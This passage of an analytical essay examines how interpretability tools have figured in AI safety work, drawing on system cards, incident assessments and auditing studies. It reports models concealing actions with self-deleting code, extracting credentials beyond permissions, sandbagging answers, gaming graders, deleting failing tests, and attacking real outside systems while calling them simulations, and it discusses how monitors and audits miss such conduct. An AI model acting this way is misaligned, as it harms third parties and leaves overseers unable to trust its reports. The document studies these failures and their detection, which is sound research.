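In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the exercise had left out the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and the guilt feature mentioned earlier became active as it considered doing this. The solution was valid, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding.

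Anthropic writes that it "sometimes mitigated training issues surfaced by this feature monitoring pipeline". This puts the case in the process-change grade, but the statement doesn't include a count or an example of a fix. Anthropic also monitored the model's behaviour during training, and those checks might have caught some of the same problems. The company says it never used feature activity directly as a training signal, which makes sense because a model trained to keep a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive in ways the feature does not detect.

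Some other investigations in the card explained misconduct but did not identify a remedy. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes taken destructive or overreaching actions while working for Anthropic's staff. In one case, a version lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the attempt.

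In that episode, turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature down stopped the search for credentials, but so did turning it up, because the model then refused the task as unsafe. In other settings, turning such a feature up moderately made the bad action more likely, and turning it up further made the model refuse. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and its bad reputation. A monitor can therefore use such a feature to find risky moments, but not to tell whether the model is about to act or to stop.

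The experiments with emotions were also hard to turn into advice. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act more destructively, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic struggled to trace the changes that training had made in these behaviours to particular features. Simple text searches of the training data were more useful for fixing the training, because they sometimes found examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

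Internal evidence added more in two cases where an early version of the model hid what it had done. In the first, the model gained unauthorized privileges by adding code to a configuration file, and made the code delete itself after running. The model wrote in a comment that this was to keep later file comparisons clean, but features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, which casts doubt on that explanation. In the second, the model saw the answer to its task and submitted it with an artificially wide margin of error. Its written reasoning already revealed the concealment, describing a margin meant to look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features mainly supported the view that the model had found the answer by accident, because no worrying features were active when it wrote the search.

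The card also reports on evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. Anthropic measured this with a tool that turns activations into sentences, which it had already used on Claude Opus 4.6. In automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding work by staff, the tool found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. Suppressing the awareness in an early version of the model moderately increased misconduct, mainly cooperation with users who wanted harmful help, but the rate stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6.

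Two further cases concerned the model's awareness of being graded. In one, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The sentences from its activations described this as a signal to possible checkers, although the model had written nothing about a grader. In the other, the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken, and the sentences again referred to grading. The autoencoder had no feature that picked this up, and Anthropic suggests it may have been too small. Because of this gap in coverage, a monitor built only from those features would have missed the model's apparent attention to its grader. Anthropic did not test whether that attention affected what the model did.

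Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because of interpretability results. The company had also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, but it doesn't credit interpretability with the outcome in its account of the release decision. Most of the white-box work was on early versions, so it could guide training but was weaker evidence about the final model.

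The company now routinely examines a model's internals before releasing it, and its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again has a white-box section. Such a section alone earns only the reported grade.

### Investigating incidents after the fact

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. To find the incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the results. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic later used interpretability to work out what the models had believed.

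The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the environment was a simulation. If it believed this, the main failure was the faulty setup. If it knew the environment was real, or avoided finding out, the model was a much larger part of the problem.

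Most of the evidence on this came from the model's words and actions. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of cases. The researchers also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the upload and made the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It dropped the original plan only when told outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

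Anthropic then examined the model's internals with two tools. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. When the model was describing its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these, descriptions from the second tool, natural language autoencoders, indicated that something was real, though the surrounding text did not.

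That is 19% of the actions. The significance of this figure depends on how often the same tool's output indicates that something is real when a model is actually working in a simulation, because the method can invent details. Anthropic calls the results from both tools inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

Anthropic found a similar hint in an unreleased research model that had attacked several outside companies. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its targets were real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. In 10 of the 210, the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable signal of this kind in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but this question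 can have produced at most 15 such answers. If the signal appeared at the same rate of about 5%, a sample of 15 would contain none roughly half the time, so its absence is little evidence of a difference between the two groups.

Anthropic says it has the most confidence in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the replays and the interpretability results, which depend more on technical choices.

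The investigation changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, but by September it attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It lists interpretability among the methods behind this change. But the comparison of 79% with 1% and the replays already support the new view, so Anthropic would probably have reached it without the internal evidence. The internal evidence therefore falls under the reported grade, though it may include a discovery about unspoken doubt.

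Observed behaviour also prompted the practical changes. Anthropic added tests that resemble the incidents, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Its earlier audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found further misconduct by watching Mythos 5 at work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs.

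### Monitors that read activations

One result from the September assessment is a good argument for monitoring a model's internals during use. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A monitor that reads activations does not have to rely on what the model writes.

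The descriptions that indicated something real in 44 of the 234 actions show what an activation monitor might look for, but not that it would work. Testing one would require setting the alarm threshold in advance and counting false alarms across ordinary use. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the same tests, so an activation monitor would also have to add something to what they already do.

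Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of simpler monitors of this kind, called probes, in public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect misuse, and the study tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a related design for Claude that combines probes with separate classifiers that read the conversation.

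The Gemini probes belong in the process-change grade because they run on a frontier developer's product, and its monitoring would work differently without them. They are meant to catch harmful requests from users, so their success is not evidence that a developer could catch a model hiding its own intentions. If probes had not worked, Google would presumably have used some other filter to monitor misuse, so interpretability probably changed only the method of monitoring.

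OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. It found a "toxic persona" feature whose activity predicted whether a model would show this wider misbehavior, and suggested using such features as an early warning. This is a discovery about how misalignment can arise. It would count as a process change only if there were a record of OpenAI changing how it trained or monitored a particular model because of the feature.

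### The risk case that METR reviewed

System cards describe many tests, but a risk report has to use them to support a conclusion, so it better shows how much weight a company gives to interpretability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case about misaligned models in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from misalignment it knows about.

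Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Findings from model internals would belong mainly in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. None of the eight claims' headings mentions interpretability.

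Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 was more explicit. It listed several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models could not undermine their own alignment assessment, including limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of sabotage skills, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The sixth item was interpretability investigations, which the company called "exploratory". At that point, interpretability was one of several kinds of evidence for one part of the company's case.

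Interpretability could still matter to the case by helping to measure the effects of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If models often recognise tests without saying so, good results on those tests are weaker evidence of safety. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to unstated awareness, so the measurements for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview are relevant. They are mildly reassuring, because suppressing the awareness produced only modest increases in misconduct.

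In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

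The counterfactual test also applies to the review. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and that reason would stand even if Anthropic's case had included no interpretability results. On this evidence, interpretability played at most a small part in the conclusion. That could change, because limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer will need much stronger evidence about what they are inclined to do, and weakly suggestive evidence from their activations will not be enough.

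Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they did not examine the models or rerun any experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says the review's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check.

### What outsiders can find out

No public release decision is known to have depended on an interpretability finding. Anthropic's published reasons for releasing Sonnet 4.5 and for restricting Mythos Preview both concern the models' capabilities. The training fixes for Mythos Preview and the probes in Gemini are the strongest public evidence that interpretability has been used, but they rank one grade below influencing a release decision.

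Companies' private records might contain stronger cases. A company could find a problem in an early version's internals, retrain the model before release, and have no remaining problem to report in the model card. It could also have examined the internals, found no evidence it trusted, and made its safety decision on other grounds. Outsiders may struggle to tell which happened.

Companies also withhold evidence for reasons that have little to do with interpretability. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much better access to the company than for the risk review. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, not about misalignment, but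 findings about a model's internals could be withheld for the same reason, particularly if they reveal how a company trains its models.

A redaction from the August risk report bears more directly on alignment. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages, then published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that the company had removed an entire incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment. The model described the section as "candid and largely faithful" overall, but wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version of the incident.

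More disclosure would help only if companies also made claims that others can test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. For example, to check the sentence about fixes in the Mythos Preview card, an outsider would need to know which problems the features revealed, when other monitors detected them, and what Anthropic then changed.

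Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident so that others could build on its analysis, and gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anyone can now read the model's reasoning and judge whether it ignored the evidence it had. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic for the activations needed to check the 44 actions where activations indicated something real.

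## Comparing interpretability with simpler methods

Examining a model's internals takes compute, specialist work and access to activations, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something that a simpler method, called a baseline, would have missed. When Anthropic investigated misconduct by Claude Mythos Preview, for example, text searches of the training data helped more in fixing the training than autoencoder features did.

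A fair baseline does the same job as the interpretability method, and researchers put as much effort into it. The right choice depends on the job:

| Job | Interpretability method | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known property, such as a harmful request | Watch autoencoder features | Train a linear probe, or ask a language model to read the text |
| Change a model's behaviour | Turn a feature up or down | Change the prompt, or steer with a contrast vector |
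| Explain why a model did something | Describe its activations | Read its answer and written reasoning |
| Find hidden behaviour | Look for clues in its activations | Talk to the model, or search its training data |
| Find how two models differ | Compare feature activity | Ask a language model to compare their answers |

Linear probes and contrast vectors also use activations, but they don't require anyone to unmix them into features. A linear probe estimates the probability that an input has some property:

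$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A contrast vector is simpler still. It is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Four of the 14 directions that Anthropic used to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were of this kind.

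People disagree about whether using probes counts as interpretability. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues on the forum LessWrong that it does not count when the users only want a classifier and never study the direction the probe finds. By that standard, the misuse probes in Gemini are a success for simpler methods.

The effort put into a baseline can decide the result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this happening repeatedly in one project. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, tried hard to find a strong baseline.

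### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that autoencoders should already be competitive on some practical task if they will eventually help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model.

The researchers tested how well classifiers could detect harmful intent in requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it came with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those that asked only how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The researchers had 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kind for checking. They also tested the classifiers on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other datasets and had jailbreaks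 and disguises that the classifiers had never seen. This test matters because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues expected features to help most on the unfamiliar requests. A linear probe draws on thousands of activations, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier limited to a few features, for concepts such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn them.

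The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar requests, even with no limit on the number of features, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it. Failure to learn is plausible because autoencoders can miss most of the true features even in artificial data that they reconstruct fairly well, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*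 also found.

The autoencoders did help the team debug its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. This probably improved the linear probe too, in which case the results understate the autoencoders' contribution. However, other researchers have found such flaws by looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe.

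Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They were also influenced by known defects, such as absorption, and by negative results from other groups. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise two of those studies in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. One tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those built on autoencoder features did no better than those built directly on activations. The other covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a plain prompt, detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did, and prompting was also better than autoencoder features at getting a model to write about a concept.

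The team kept autoencoders for exploratory work, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Marks replied that the harmful-intent test could not show much about autoencoders. Even with a perfect set of features, he would not expect a classifier limited to a few of them to generalise much better than a linear probe. He thought a fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those for gender from a classifier that should ignore it. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had worked well on the task where his group had tried removing features.

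A member of the DeepMind team answered that developers need to detect harmful intent, so the gap still counts against autoencoders. They added that it "should not be this hard to find good use cases" if the method were as good as people had hoped.

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides. In the tests that autoencoders lost, someone had already named the concept to detect or steer. Probes and prompts work well for named concepts, but neither can list concepts that nobody has thought of. An autoencoder produces such a list, which researchers can search for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines people click on. This is a good reason not to dismiss autoencoders because of the probing results. But discovery also needs a baseline, since a language model can read a pile of texts and propose what they have in common.

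*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse autoencoder method with a simpler baseline for finding how two models differ. The researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The autoencoder method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passes the answers through a third model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. In the baseline, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups the notes that recur. The researchers then tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts.

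The two methods were about equally accurate, and the differences they found were about equally interesting. Both detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The researchers confirmed this by counting, and found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The baseline identified the tables themselves, while the autoencoder method identified more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw them. In another pair of models, only the baseline detected that one model's answers were about a seventh as long as the other's.

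Researchers had trained one model to assume its user was a woman. Both methods missed this because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. The autoencoder had no advantage here because it processed only text. A method that reads the model's own activations might have found the assumption, and interpretability should be most useful in cases like this.

### Turning activations into sentences

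Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders for such cases. They need no list of features, because the description of an activation is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$.
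2. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and predicts the original vector. It never sees $h$.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, and adjusts the reconstructor to predict better from them.

Both copies are therefore minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's prediction. A verbalizer with no preparation writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. This typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and the training described above raised the figure to 60 to 80%.

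Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any obvious cue. The only plausible cue was the user's later mention of vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They later found such examples, which is strong evidence for their explanation. A search for training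 examples whose prompt and response were in different languages would also have found them, but someone would have had to think of running it.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool returned its result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

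The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions showed this awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but 16% is not an estimate of how often the model believed it was being tested. The researchers flagged a transcript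 if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness, so sampling more tokens would have raised the percentage.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it thinks the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they object that the question could prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie.

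### How a fluent description can be wrong

Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "sheep" whenever the text was about goats, the reconstructor could learn to turn "sheep" into the activation for goats, and the false description would earn a high score. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

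Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the points in them or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate, because a false description would still be false after paraphrasing.

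Many claims in these descriptions are false. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. In a broader check, claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

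A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but an invented thought is much harder to catch, and the verbalizer, as a language model, is good at producing plausible guesses about what a model is thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that tools of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model they are supposed to describe. The same work found that the transcript alone is enough to pass existing tests of these tools.

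One way to test a description's claims about the model's reasoning is to edit them and see whether its behaviour changes. The difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original descriptions gives a steering vector:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the result, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't say which kind of number to give, so it probably changed something the model used to choose. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

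Longer training does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions for Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model. The descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even while the reconstruction score was still improving. Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of false claims by training the reconstructor to predict the whole range of activations that fit a description.

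### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing tools, but it predates natural language autoencoders. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting them. A Claude model then investigated each version with different tools and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

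| Tools available to the investigator | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also having the target continue raw text, using prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Also having the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Also writing the start of the target's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
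| Also steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only prompt the target, and they need a helper model to write many varied prompts to work well. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets. On targets with stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any group.

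Some targets expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. Two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 of 16, so comparing the autoencoder only with conversation would have made it look essential when it wasn't.

An investigator can also fail to use a clue that a tool provides. One target cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

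### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to have one odd behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied behaviour that arose by itself in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

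They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also use an autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B, the models under study. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had worked overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

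The tools changed some predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made them better. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is the most serious evidence against using these tools to explain everyday behaviour, but it has two limits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that can intervene could just run the experiment. Opus 4.8 is also far more capable than the models it was predicting, so it could infer a lot from the text alone.

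The second limit matters for frontier models. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information it could not report from the text alone. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to it would have little use for the descriptions. No stronger reader is available for the most capable model, and results on small models don't show how descriptions of its activations would compare with reading the text.

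### One auditing game with three baselines

In Anthropic's own benchmark for natural language autoencoders, how well the method compares depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers deliberately misaligned a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for the test. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeds if it discovers that the model knows these are reward-model biases.

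| Training data the auditor can search | Without a natural language autoencoder | With one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins under 3% of the time | Wins 12–15% of the time |
| Only the early data, which includes the invented documents | Does well by searching | No improvement |
| All of it | Does worse than with the early data alone | Improves |

An auditor without training data is at least four times as likely to win when it uses the natural language autoencoder. In a typical successful run, the auditor gets the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then finds a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, so this knowledge came from the target model, which also supplied the verbalizer's starting weights.

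With only the early data, the auditor searches for "reward model" and finds the documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions are then "almost a distraction". An ordinary sparse autoencoder did not help reliably in any of the settings. In an earlier version of the game, auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on general text, so the autoencoder may have helped mainly as a way to search the target's data. Marks notes that ordinary semantic search (search by meaning) was also a good baseline in that version.

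The right comparison depends on who is auditing. Outsiders auditing a downloadable model usually have its parameters but not its training data, so the first row fits them best. A developer auditing its own model can search everything, as in the third row. The auditor in that row wrongly assumed that the cause lay in the later stages of training and spent most of its searches there. An instruction to search the early data as well might have helped as much as the natural language autoencoder did, with almost no extra effort.

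Search succeeds in this game because the training data includes documents describing the problem. Anthropic points out that in a real case such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. Search would then be a much weaker baseline. The natural language autoencoder might also do worse, since in the game it could use a phrase that the model had learned from those documents.

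## How skeptics and proponents come to disagree

Skeptics and proponents of interpretability agree about most of the experimental results. Few people on either side deny that autoencoders run on very large models, that they leave part of the activations unexplained, or that simpler methods often do as well. Yet some researchers think the field is close to success, and others think it is a dead end. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying fast while people in the field had grown used to responses between skepticism and dismissal. Researchers disagree partly because they apply different tests of success without saying so, but some disagreements remain even when they settle on one test.

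### Four statements and the tests behind them

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues recalled a worry that a method which did not scale could not help with safety. That worry treats working on large models as a condition for using a method in decisions. It does not follow that a method which does scale will help, though readers can easily draw that conclusion. The condition also has exceptions. A developer might learn from a small model that some kind of training data causes trouble, and leave that data out when training a large one. But anyone who wants to know what a particular frontier model is doing has to examine that model.

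The skeptic who opened the 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued instead that existing work explained little of what makes models perform well, and so was probably a long way from being useful. The skeptic still called the field a reasonable bet, and wanted more projects that tried to do something practical and compared the result with other methods.

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), touches on all three tests. He cites the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet as progress on a modern commercial model, but says that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found only a small fraction. His goal is a checkup, which he likens to an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability getting there within 5 to 10 years,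 and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His main evidence for these claims about use is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A month later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) replied, in a sense, by arguing that high coverage is probably out of reach and that use has not materialised. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it leaves out the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

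Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record since 2015. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

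| Statement | Test it relies on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues: a method that cannot scale cannot help with safety | Application at size, as a condition for use | A finding in a small model that changes how a developer trains a large one |
| Skeptical opening of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*: the field explains little, so it is probably far from useful | Coverage, as a sign of use | A useful method that explains very little |
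| Amodei: a reliable checkup is 5 to 10 years away | Use, reached through growing coverage | Many more known features and circuits, but no better checkups |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott: full explanations are out of reach and the returns are close to nil | Coverage and use | A detailed explanation that improves a safety decision more than a simpler method would |

### Two exchanges in which both sides are right

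Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, exist at all. One saw these heads as evidence that language models contain structure people can understand, arguing that models could have been a complete mess inside but evidently aren't. Another replied that there are no induction heads, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well.

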